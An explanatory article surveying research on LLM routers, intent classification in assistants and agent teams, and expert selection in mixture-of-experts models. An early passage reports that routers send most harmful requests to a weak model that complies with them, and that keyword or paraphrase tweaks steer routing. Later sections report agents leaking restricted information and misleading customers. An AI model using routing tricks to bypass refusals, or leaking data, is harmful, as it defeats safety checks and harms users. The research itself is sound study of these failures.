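| Easy LeetCode problems | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 51 | 24 | 7 |
| Single-operation sums | 100 | 98 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 64 |
| Translation | 100 | 93.8 | 97.9 | 48.9 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Harder mathematics | 100 | 90 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
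| Writing | 20 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 75 | 70 |
| Harmful requests | 4 | 8 | 48 | 50 | 69.3 | 10 |

A router that judged difficulty would have sent nearly all of the first four groups to the weak model. The open-source routers instead sent most of them to the strong model. Amazon's routers kept most of the simple programming requests away from the strong model, but not the sums or translations. The matrix factorization router sent all the simple requests to GPT-4o except some of the factual questions.

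Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. When Kassem and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 0.8 on the matrix factorization router, the share of mathematics questions sent to GPT-4o fell from 100% to zero, and other categories such as role-play also moved to the weak model. The router evidently gave most mathematics questions similar scores, however hard they were.

Most harmful requests went to the weak model, Mistral 7B, which complied with all of them. GPT-4o refused every plainly worded one. With the matrix factorization router, about 96% of those requests would therefore have succeeded, compared with none if GPT-4o had handled everything. Kassem and colleagues suspected that the training data caused this routing, because 45 of 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled training examples.

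The researchers found nothing worrying in how the router handled the 200 messages with personal information. It split them fairly evenly, sending slightly more to GPT-4o. But the researchers counted only where the messages went, not what happened to the personal details afterwards.

Adding mathematical or programming keywords to requests about writing, science or role-play changed the router's choice in 98% of cases on average, a weakness that attackers can exploit. Lu and colleagues paraphrased requests, substituted synonyms and added typing errors, and found that several routers, including the commercial ones, often switched models even though the meaning had not changed.

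The DSC tests used models from 2024 and earlier, but Wang and colleagues found much the same problem in 2026. They took pairs of questions and checked whether the harder one went to the stronger model. Their measure, called gamma, is

(pairs where it did − pairs where it went to the weaker model) / (all such pairs, leaving out ties).

A gamma of 1 means the harder question always gets the stronger model, and 0 means difficulty has no effect. No commercial setting scored above +0.18, at which the harder question gets the stronger model in 59% of pairs. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one dataset to the same model, so they were probably responding to the kind of question. Within a single dataset, gamma averaged at most +0.21.

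In five settings, routers also tended to send questions with long answers to cheaper models, although these questions were usually harder. A router might learn this because every right answer counts the same in a benchmark, but a long answer from an expensive model costs much more than a short one. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, giving the strong model the fifth of questions with the shortest answers was only 1.6 points less accurate than giving it the hardest fifth, and cost 1.5% as much.

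### Whether the hardest questions should go to the strong model

The same measure of success gives a router little reason to send the hardest questions to the strong model. Wang and colleagues explain this with the Rasch model, a standard way of describing test results. It says that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(d − θ)).

If the strong model's ability is 2 and the weak model's is 0, their chances of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 are 73% and 27%, so using the strong model adds 46 percentage points. On a question of difficulty 5, the chances are 4.7% and 0.7%, so it adds only 4. In the researchers' data, accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the strong model got the second-hardest fifth of questions than when it got the hardest fifth.

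Under the cost rule for two models, a router should send a question that both models will almost certainly fail to the cheaper one. Wang and colleagues argue that users would still want the more capable model to try, and would ask it themselves if they knew that a weaker one had answered. They propose scoring routers partly on how many hard questions the routers send to the stronger model, but accept that this is a value judgment and make it optional. The disagreement is about whether a better failed attempt is worth anything to the user. A long proof with one mistake may well be useful, but right-or-wrong grading gives it the same zero as a worse attempt.

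### Non-technical work

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, said in June 2026 that routers underrate non-technical work. He based this on experience rather than measurement.

The DSC results partly fit his observation. The matrix factorization router sent all the harder mathematics questions to GPT-4o but only 20% of the writing questions, and the other two open-source routers also sent it a much larger share of mathematics than of writing. These figures rest on about 20 questions per category. But Amazon's routers treated the two categories almost alike, and all three open-source routers sent GPT-4o nearly every translation, which isn't technical work either.

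A low share also doesn't prove that writing requests got worse answers, since the weak model may have answered them well enough. To test Mollick's claim, researchers would need people to compare both models' answers to the same non-technical requests.

### Routers that settle on one model

Some routers barely distinguish between requests. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) examined a router trained on data in which the cheapest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of questions. The router learned to choose that model almost every time. It wrongly sent 621 harder questions to the cheapest model and only one easier question to a more expensive model. Training on randomly shuffled labels gave the same 79.3% accuracy, so the content of the questions had not improved the router's accuracy.

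The router's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 39.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Since it almost always chose the cheapest model, that model was probably the right choice for only about 39% of them. Retraining the router to give each class equal importance lowered its overall accuracy to 41.6%, but it then identified some of the questions that needed a larger model. The questions therefore contained useful information that the router's original training did not reward it for using. The original router responded only slightly to differences between questions, and mostly to their length.

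Routers can also drift toward the most expensive model. Moslem and Kelleher describe work by Lai and Ye (2026) on this problem, which they call routing collapse and which gets worse as the budget grows. Many routers choose the model with the highest value of

predicted accuracy − λ × predicted cost,

where λ sets how much cost matters. With a generous budget, λ is close to zero and the highest predicted accuracy wins. If the router has mainly learned which model is strongest on average, that will be the same model nearly every time.

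Evidence suggests that many routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that their accuracies clustered together, far below that of an oracle that always picks the best model for each question. It attributes this to routers learning general patterns of model strength, because the strongest model on average isn't always the most reliable on a particular question. Li and colleagues similarly found that the leading methods performed about as well as a rule that gives each dataset to its single best model.

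The routers did worst on questions that few models could answer. A test with 20 small models included 410 questions that at most three of the models answered correctly. Li and colleagues report figures for two routers, which got 24.6% and 23.2% of these questions right. This was better than choosing models at random, which would have got at most 15% right, but the routers still missed about three quarters of the questions that a better choice of model could have answered correctly.

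### Problems with the benchmarks

The gap between routers and the oracle probably exaggerates how much better a router could do. If 20 models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. The oracle's score would include that lucky guess, which no router could have predicted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they collected only one answer per model for each question, and that a model's answers can vary between attempts.

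*Who Routes the Router*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, identifies three weaknesses in earlier benchmarks: too few kinds of task, unbalanced sets of models and overly simple evaluation methods. Its own benchmark uses more varied tasks, models with complementary strengths and several measures of performance.

RouteLLM's routers had, on average, halved the use of the strong model on the MT-Bench conversation test, but the DSC study found that they treated mathematics and writing very differently.

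A benchmark's conclusion about whether routing helps can depend on which models it includes. Li and colleagues found that different small models led in different subjects, with a specialised programming model among the leaders in code. Wang and colleagues, who tested mostly large general-purpose models, found so little specialisation that there was almost nothing to gain from routing by subject. These results can both be right, because a router has more useful choices to make when its models have different strengths. A benchmark with such models will therefore show more benefit from routing than a company with two general-purpose models should expect.

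A single score can also hide a decision about priorities. Lu and colleagues combine accuracy A with a cost score C, which runs from 0 for the most expensive model to 1 for the cheapest:

score = 1.1 × A × C / (0.1 × A + C).

A router with 70% accuracy that costs about $0.94 per thousand questions has a C of 0.5. If its cost doubles, its score falls only from 67.5% to 66.3%. A company that cares more about cost could reasonably rank the same routers differently.

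Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues chose 20 models in early June 2026 and added six more in mid-August. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the two models in the random baseline that beat the commercial routers, came out only on August 13. A stored set of answers can't show how a router will handle models released after the answers were collected. Wang and colleagues also used only English questions.

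The tests are also limited by automatic grading, which is harder for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence or a business plan because, unlike mathematics problems, they have no answer to check. Wang and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, except for one set of professional tasks that a language model graded against detailed criteria. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says it trains its router on how models perform in developers' real work rather than on benchmark scores. It reports higher user satisfaction at lower cost than with frontier models. User satisfaction can be measured for work without an answer key, but satisfied users may have missed mistakes.

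### Cloudflare's Auto Router and long conversations

Most of these benchmarks test one question at a time, but companies increasingly use routers for agents that take many steps. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, its Auto Router, which weighs expected quality against token costs, cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and had a success rate ten percentage points lower.

Those two figures don't show whether the classifier chose well, because random routing could produce the same result. If a nearly free model succeeded 15 points less often than Opus 5.5, sending a random third of requests to Opus 5.5 and the rest to the cheap model would also cost about a third as much as using Opus 5.5 alone and score ten points lower. If the gap on Cloudflare's tasks were smaller than 15 points, random routing would score higher than the router at about the same cost.

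The router's classifier scores four things, including the stakes of a task. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how the router keeps track of those stakes over a long agent session. A user might begin by saying that an agent is working on a hospital's live patient records. Forty steps later, the request may be to rename a column, which looks simple and harmless on its own. A router that scores only the latest request could give this step to a weak model, even though a mistake could damage the records.

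TrueFoundry classifies every turn but never moves a conversation back to a weaker model. This protects the hospital task if an early message triggers the stronger model, but one request misjudged as difficult can make the rest of a simple conversation expensive. LiteLLM stopped keeping conversations on one model by default after finding that this lowered quality without saving money. Its router now classifies each turn, and its language-model classifier reads only the last three user messages by default, so by the fourth message it would no longer read a warning given in the first.

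In LiteLLM's test on 21 command-line tasks, giving one classifier three messages instead of one raised the number of solved tasks from 14 to 16 but increased the cost by 44%. A router with a newer classifier also solved 16 while reading only one message, matching Opus 5 at 27% lower cost. Sixteen successes in 21 tasks are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to 89%, so the test is too small to establish how much of a conversation a router should read. Tests of single questions also leave out the extra processing required when a router switches models partway through a conversation, because the new model can't reuse the previous model's stored processing.

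## Experiments on wrong intent labels in assistants and agent teams

A customer-service assistant usually sorts requests by what the user wants, not by how hard they are. It gives each request a label, called an intent, that selects a script, a tool or a specialist agent, which is a language model with its own instructions and tools. A wrong label can do more damage than routing to a weak model, because the selected component may have no way to do what the user wants.

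### A disputed charge labeled as a refund

Suppose a bank customer writes, "There's a $240 hotel charge on my card and I've never stayed there. I want my money back." The right label is "disputed charge", but the classifier picks "refund request". Each later stage then has less of the original message to work with:

1. A form-filling stage extracts what a refund needs: merchant, amount, date and reason. The form has no field for whether the customer made the purchase, so "I've never stayed there" becomes "service not used".
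2. The refund agent receives the form, not the message. It can look up the hotel's refund policy, but it can't block the card or open a fraud case.
3. A writing stage explains politely that the cancellation deadline has passed.
4. A quality check compares the reply with the label and approves it, since it is a perfectly good reply to a refund request.

A thief can still use the customer's card. If the refund form had required a booking number, the customer couldn't have supplied one, and the missing number might have exposed the mistake.

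Phrases like "money back" easily mislead a classifier that matches keywords. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tested routing on 26 requests labeled by experts. In ten of them, the surface cues were missing or misleading, although the description made the intent clear. A router that relied on the cues got all ten wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the description, got all ten right, and so did a much simpler text-based router. A bank could avoid this mistake with a simple router, but the ten cases were designed to defeat keyword matching, so they don't show how often real customers would run into it.

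### Running the pipeline with the right labels

Researchers can measure the effect of such mistakes by running the same requests through the system twice, first with the classifier's predicted labels and then with gold labels, the correct labels supplied by the experimenter. If everything after the classifier stays the same, the difference in final results is due to the classifier's errors.

The method comes from older language-processing software, in which one program might analyse a sentence's grammar and another use the analysis to work out who did what to whom. Finkel, Manning and Ng described in 2006 how errors build up in such a pipeline when each stage passes on only its best guess. They had each stage pass on a sample of possible answers instead. In the bank example, the refund agent would then also receive "disputed charge", which was a close second.

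Here is an invented result for 1,000 requests to the bank:

| Classifier's label | Requests | Resolved with predicted labels | Resolved with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 745 | 745 |
| Wrong | 100 | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 820 |

The classifier's errors cost 60 requests, or 6 percentage points. Another 180 requests fail even with perfect labels. In general,

cost of errors = share mislabeled × (success with gold labels − success with predicted labels),

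where both success rates are for the mislabeled requests only. Here that is 0.10 × (75% − 15%) = 6 points. Using the 83% success rate of the correctly labeled requests instead of the 75% would overstate the cost, because requests that confuse the classifier may also be harder for the later stages.

### What gold labels change for agents

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested tool selection by giving six models 175 office tasks in a simulated software company with more than 18,000 tools. In one condition the agent had to search for its tools, and in the other it received a short list of the right ones. Receiving the right tools raised the average score by 8.4 points out of 100. The gain was 17.2 points for GPT-5-mini but only 2.1 for GPT-5, so stronger models lost much less by choosing for themselves. Even with the right tools, no model fully completed more than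 48% of the tasks.

Wrong tool choices explain only part of the 8.4 points. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with the supplied tools but failed when it had to search. In half of them, the agent found the right tools but neglected the detailed instructions, for example by deleting only some of the code repositories it was told to delete. They suspect that searching filled the model's context with distracting material. The gold condition removed that material as well as the selection errors.

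A third run with random labels can help separate these effects. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, studied a system that suggests the next tool based on past tasks. They replaced its suggestions with random tools and then with the correct one. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Suggested tool | Mistral Small 3.2 | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 E4B |
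|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion system | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| Predicted | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| Random | 0.571 | 0.663 | 0.553 |
| Correct | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |

For two of the three models, the predicted suggestions were no better than random ones. Hwang and colleagues found that the system helped mainly by getting agents to try more tools, and that a single instruction not to give up worked about as well. When the suggestions were correct, only 4% of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong tool. Agents more often gave up without calling a tool, called one too early or supplied the wrong details.

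Gold labels can also make a system worse if the experimenter inserts them clumsily. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) forced models to start a tool call with the correct tool's name. In all three comparisons, the models scored lower than when they wrote the call freely, in one case 0.55 against 0.77. The forced name disrupted the format the model normally used, and the resulting mistakes in the rest of the call outweighed the benefit of the right name. Using the difference between these scores to measure the harm from wrong labels would wrongly suggest that they helped.

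Ordinary variation between runs is another problem. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, restarted failed runs by teams of agents from a faulty step, either unchanged or replaced with a correction written by a language model. On a set of school mathematics problems, replaying the unchanged step rescued 42.1% of failed runs, and correcting it rescued only 7 percentage points more, a difference that could be chance. With another team on a general knowledge test, the correction raised the rescue rate from 1% to 47%. An experimenter who compared one run using the predicted label with one using the gold label could easily mistake a lucky second attempt for the effect of a better label.

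### How much of the failure comes from the label

Researchers can also test each stage separately. *MindTrellis* (2026) describes a tool for building maps of knowledge, in which a classifier decides whether a user wants to look something up, change the map or expand part of it. The researchers tested the later stages on correctly routed inputs, so the classifier's errors didn't affect those results. The classifier was right on 91.4% of 152 inputs. Nine of its 13 or so errors confused looking something up with expanding the map, which both involve retrieving information. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) studied a system that analyses reviews of scientific papers and has a classifier that made more errors than the one in *MindTrellis*. It compared later errors after right and wrong classifications, and found that wrong classifications caused some later errors but most had other causes.

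Tool selection matters more when the set of tools is very large. In *ToolWeaver* (2026), which drew on about 47,000 programming interfaces, choosing the wrong tool accounted for 71% of failures on the simplest group of tasks and 95% on the most complex. *Hell or High Water* (2025) attributed 53% to 66% of failures to searches that never found the correct tool.

These shares partly reflect how the researchers counted. ToolWeaver's analysis checked the tool first and the details of the call only if the tool was right, so a run with both mistakes counted as a wrong tool. The share of errors in the details fell to 4.9% on the hardest tasks because so few runs passed the first check. A gold-label run avoids this problem because it shows what happens once the tool is right.

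Researchers can also measure how errors spread by inserting one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each task with and without an inserted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They then combined these measurements along the paths messages took through the team to predict how sensitive each condition was to errors. If one agent passes on half of an error and the next passes on 40% of what it receives, a fifth of the error reaches the end. The predicted ranking of conditions had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. This approach doesn't need gold labels, because the unaltered run doesn't have to be correct. It can show where an error would do the most harm, but not how often a classifier would make one.

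### Requests that fit no label

The gold-label experiment depends on every request having a right label, but some requests have none. A customer might ask the bank's assistant whether a hotel can legally charge for a missing towel. A classifier that has to choose from the bank's list of labels may well pick "disputed charge" and route the customer into a fraud report.

Until 2019, datasets for training intent classifiers mostly ignored out-of-scope requests, which match none of the intents a system supports. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues introduced a dataset that included them, now known as CLINC150, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). According to *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020), it covers 150 intents, with 15 in each of ten domains such as banking and travel.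 It also has 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Larson and colleagues found that classifiers handled the supported intents well but struggled to recognise the out-of-scope requests.

The dataset provides 100 out-of-scope requests for training, 100 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. A hundred examples can't represent every request that falls outside a bank's services. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) used no out-of-scope requests for training and put all 1,200 in the test set, which is closer to what an operator faces.

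Leaving out-of-scope requests out of a test can hide a classifier's failure to recognize them. One version of the test set has 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. A classifier that gets 95% of the supported requests right but never answers "none of these" scores 78% on the full set. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) notes that two earlier studies using language models dropped the out-of-scope requests.

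Larger models are not necessarily better at detecting out-of-scope requests. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was best at naming supported intents. Much smaller models based on BERT, a language model from 2018, were worst at this but best at detecting out-of-scope requests. All the large models improved at detecting these requests when the researchers first shortened the list of possible labels, perhaps because a long list is more likely to contain something that almost fits. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but an operator can't infer that from their scores on supported intents.

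### Wrong instructions and hand-offs in agent teams

When one agent delegates work to another, the label is often a paragraph of instructions, and there may be no agreed correct version to compare it with. Researchers therefore study traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven systems in which language models work in teams. Experts read 150 traces closely and defined 14 types of failure, and a language model then used those definitions to code a collection of 1,642 traces. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives shares that match the original study's. These are the ones most relevant to instructions and hand-offs:

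| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| Approving wrong output | 9.1% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Withholding information | 0.8% |

None of these is a direct count of misrouted requests. The first type applies when the instructions were right and the agent didn't follow them. In the bank example, the refund agent followed its instructions exactly, so a coder would have to attribute the error to the classifier or to the failure to ask the customer a question.

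Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The human experts reached 0.88, but on only 15 traces. The language model reached 0.77 against the experts, with 94% of its judgments correct. Those two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, mainly because most failure types are absent from most traces. The model's agreement with the experts is good enough to support the larger shares. The smallest shares are much less reliable, since an annotator that gets 6% of its judgments wrong could easily miss a type that makes up 1% of failures, or report it where it is absent.

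Later researchers have reused the scheme with similar agreement. In *Aegis* (2025), three experts reached a kappa of 0.85 on errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted. Finding the step that caused a failure is harder. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats expert disagreement about that step as legitimate, because experts can differ on how the agents should have approached the task. In the bank example, one expert might blame the classifier and another might blame the form.

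The shares of failure types also vary with the team's design. Ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.9% of failures in the original study, but it was one of the two dominant types in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where agents could consult a stronger model. Coders in the 2026 study agreed on the main failure type in 87.5% of cases.

Mistakes at the start seem especially harmful. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that the vast majority of failures that a team never recovered from began with a flawed plan in the first step. When GPT-4o, an older model, was the planner, it introduced an error in 11% of cases on one test and 40% on another.

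Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested hand-offs directly, using simulated office work and ten recent models. In one task, the agents had to send a contract to a reviewer. Only one reviewer had access to the company policy needed to spot a serious problem. In 149 of 240 runs, the agents sent the contract to a different reviewer, often because that reviewer seemed more confident. The misrouting rate ranged from 17% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% with Mistral Large 3. Reviewers who received misrouted contracts were less likely to find the problem. Removing time pressure reduced misrouting more than any other change the researchers tried. The failure reached approval in only 6 of the 240 runs, because later steps stopped the rest.

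In another of their tasks, information was lost as it passed through a form. A finance manager says in a meeting that they are inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee hasn't approved it. The first written summary misstated the status of the decision in 3 of 146 runs. The customer database, the next record in the chain, misstated it in 43 of 150. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misled the customer about whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval.

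### Which errors later stages catch

A wrong label is easiest to catch when it makes the next step impossible, such as when a form lacks a required number or a tool returns an error. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues saw weaker models such as GPT-4.1 look for a missing tool only after a call had returned an error. Catching an error still takes time and doesn't guarantee recovery. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), most models completed fewer tasks when they made more tool-call errors.

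A misrouted request may not produce an error message. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Response*, built 600 test requests from patterns seen at a real financial institution. The system had to choose a service, identify the investment fund or account concerned and decide whether to proceed or stop, for example because the customer lacked permission. A model without the institution's rules chose the right service in 94% of 200 cases but got the whole route right in only 41%. It went ahead in 96 of the 126 cases where it should have stopped. All 200 outputs were in the correct format, so a check for missing or malformed fields would have passed every one. Giving the model the rules raised its whole-route score to 95.5%, so most of the errors came from missing information, not from misunderstanding the customer.

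*MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs by agent teams often finish without any hard error signal. Huang and colleagues found smaller mistakes, which didn't decide the outcome on their own, in 54% of successful runs and 75% of failed ones. Failed tool use made up 24.5% of these mistakes, and misunderstandings of the task or role made up only 2.8%. The 2.8% figure may be too low, because a failed call leaves an error message in the trace while a misunderstanding can look like normal work.

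Among the mistakes whose outcome Huang and colleagues could determine, agents repaired or worked around 72% and carried 28% forward. The agent that made the mistake usually dealt with it. Other ordinary team members repaired only 42 of all 3,044 mistakes, and a managing agent stepped in for 298. Adding agents therefore doesn't by itself provide much checking. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, a specialist disclosed restricted information 73 times to an agent relaying a request, and that agent passed it on 70 times.

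The final answer can also fail to address the request when the label was right. In *Beyond Facts*, Yijie Hao (2025) tested models on 20,068 problems, many with several conditions, and found that even leading models of the time often ignored part of a question or answered something the user hadn't asked. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues give the example of an agent that was told to send someone a direct message but found a tool for posting to a channel, posted there and tagged the person. The tool worked, so its response would not have revealed the mistake.

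Stricter checks catch more of these errors but also stop correct work. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) tested 20 runs in which language models extracted the data for a satellite test, and compared them with a gold run that used the correct data. Without checks, 16 runs led to the same test decisions as the gold run, and one produced a wrong result without any warning. An early set of strict checks stopped five runs whose data were correct. After repairs to the pipeline, the strict checks stopped only one, and a less strict policy let all 20 finish with the same decisions as the gold run.

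## Studies of expert selection inside mixture-of-experts models

An intent label covers a whole request, and anyone with access to the logs can read it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the gating networks make thousands of much smaller choices to produce a single answer, and nobody has a list of the correct choices.

### How a gating network picks experts

Inside a language model, each token is a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. A mixture-of-experts layer handles the token like this:

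1. The gating network uses the hidden state to give every expert a score.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns those k scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Each chosen expert processes the hidden state, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.
5. The next layer repeats the process with its own gating network and its own experts.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, write this as a formula for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Let x be the hidden state, sᵢ the score of expert i, Eᵢ(x) that expert's output and T the set of k chosen experts. The weights and the layer's output y are

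gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over the experts j in T,

y = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in T.

Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 2. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert's output is a single number.

| Expert | Output | Score | Score after a tiny change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 3 | −6 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

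With the original scores, the gating network selects experts 1 and 2. Their weights are 0.69 and 0.31, so the output is 0.69 × 10 + 0.31 × 4 = 8.14. After the change, it selects experts 1 and 3, and the output is 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 6 = 5.04. If expert 2's score had fallen by 0.01 but stayed above expert 3's, the output would have changed by only about 0.01.

Real outputs are much longer. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, each is a list of 2,880 numbers. The model has 24 layers of 32 experts and uses four experts per layer for each token, so a 500-token answer involves 12,000 separate selections of four experts.

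### Why nobody can simply read the label

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a gating network only multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of numbers, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar experts. The network has no list of subjects to choose from. The hidden state depends on the surrounding text as well as the token. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about everyday life or programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

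In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each expert covers one subject. For every expert in a layer, they found the 20 internal features that best predicted when the gating network would choose it, had a language model describe each feature, and grouped the descriptions by meaning. An expert with one subject would have all 20 in one group, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 17 groups. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a small open research model. Experts therefore have some theme, but each also handles many unrelated things. A language model predicted the gating network's choices better from descriptions that combined several features than from descriptions based on which tokens an expert received, scoring 0.49 against 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b.

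The way these models are trained helps explain why experts handle a mixture of subjects. A model router chooses among models that are already trained, whereas a gating network and its experts are trained together. Without some correction, a few experts tend to get most of the tokens and the rest learn little, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. Lasy and colleagues argue that this penalty can spread a single subject across many experts. If a small training batch contains mostly medical text, spreading its tokens evenly means sending medical text to every expert. They also suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert more easily because they rarely appear together.

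Because the experts and the gating network are trained together, there is also no predefined correct expert for a token. Each expert learns to handle the tokens the gating network sends it during training, so researchers can judge a choice of expert only by the model's output.

### What poor expert choices cost

Researchers have no gold labels for expert selection, so they look for routing that would have worked better and compare it with the model's own. Li, Li and Zhou (2025) did this in *C3PO* for OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE on six benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense. Their oracle used the correct answer to each question to adjust the expert weights.

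C3PO is a practical method that chooses expert weights for a new question without needing the correct answer. It finds similar questions that the model has already answered correctly, adjusts the weights to do better on those, and uses the adjusted weights for the new question. It changes the weights only in the last five layers, where adjustment helped most, but still needs six to seven times as much computation as an ordinary answer.

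The same three researchers avoided that extra computation at run time in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025). Their method, RoMA, retrains the gating networks once, on 49,000 examples, and leaves the experts unchanged. The gating networks learn to route each question more like the three most similar questions that the model answered correctly. The tests covered eight benchmarks and added a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

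| Method and model | Own routing | Improved routing | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO, OLMoE | 69.9 | 79.2 | 85.2 |
| C3PO, DeepSeekMoE | 66.4 | 74.4 | 80.8 |
| RoMA, OLMoE | 67.6 | 76.2 | 81.1 |
| RoMA, DeepSeekMoE | 66.6 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| RoMA, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.0 | 79.5 | 83.8 |

As with model routers, the oracle probably exaggerates the gap, here because a search given the right answer can keep adjusting weights until the model picks it.

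The improved figures are better evidence, but not all of the gain comes from correcting bad choices. C3PO also uses extra solved questions, and just putting such questions in the prompt raised OLMoE's accuracy from 69.9% to 73.7%. For RoMA, ordinary retraining of OLMoE's gating networks raised accuracy from 67.6% to 71.6%, so copying the routing of similar questions accounts for about half of the total gain. That half seems to depend on which questions are chosen, because copying the routing of random ones left accuracy at 67.8%. RoMA's training data contained no mathematics, and OLMoE gained only 3.9 points on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, compared with 11.2 on the general knowledge test MMLU.

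The experts that the gating network missed usually ranked just below its cutoff. In OLMoE, which keeps eight of 64 experts, 71.3% of the experts that C3PO ended up with were already in the gating network's top eight, and 99.8% were in its top 20.

The gating networks also choose much better than chance. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) examined three layers in each of six models, including OLMoE and a DeepSeek model. They measured how much of a token's hidden state lay outside the patterns its experts usually handle. In all 18 layers, this amount was lower for the chosen experts than for alternatives that handled a similar share of traffic. It was typically about 28% higher for the alternatives. This is compatible with the gap that C3PO found, since experts can suit a token well without being the ones most likely to produce the right answer.

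The gap also doesn't prove that a better gating network design would have produced a better model. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained small models with five variants of one routing design and found no meaningful difference in how well they predicted text. A standard gating network did slightly better, but much of its advantage came from having more parameters. Experts that learn alongside a gating network can probably adapt to many ways of dividing the work. But these models had at most 84 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

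### When training and serving software choose different experts

The same model can also choose different experts for the same text depending on which program runs it. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a program scores them and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with fast serving software and update the model with separate training software. The serving and training software add up numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. This has only a slight effect in an ordinary model, but it can make a mixture-of-experts model pick a different expert when two are nearly tied, as in the four-expert example.

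Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program and then ran the same text through a second program. About 10% of the gating networks' choices differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. If the differences had been independent across the model's 48 layers, more than 99% of tokens would have been affected, so the differences must cluster somewhat in particular tokens. The two programs' probabilities for a token differed by more than a factor of two about ten times as often as in a comparable model without experts.

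When the serving and training software choose different experts for the same text, the training update does harm by adjusting experts that didn't produce the answer and can leave alone some that did, even though neither program has made a mistake. Ma and colleagues introduced routing replay, which records the experts the serving software used and makes the training software use the same ones. The training software still computes the weight given to each expert, so the gating network can still be trained. Routing replay made large disagreements between the two programs about ten times rarer and training only about 3% longer.

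In one comparison, training without replay collapsed after 60 steps, and the model's best average on four mathematics tests was 62.2%. With replay, training ran for all 180 planned steps and the average reached 71.8%. Replay also raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 31.8% to 38.6%. None of the runs with replay collapsed. A training algorithm called GSPO also prevented collapse without replay, and the model averaged 66.8% on the mathematics tests. Adding replay raised that average to 69.0%. Replay changes little except which experts the training software uses, so these results are good evidence that the mismatch causes much of the instability.

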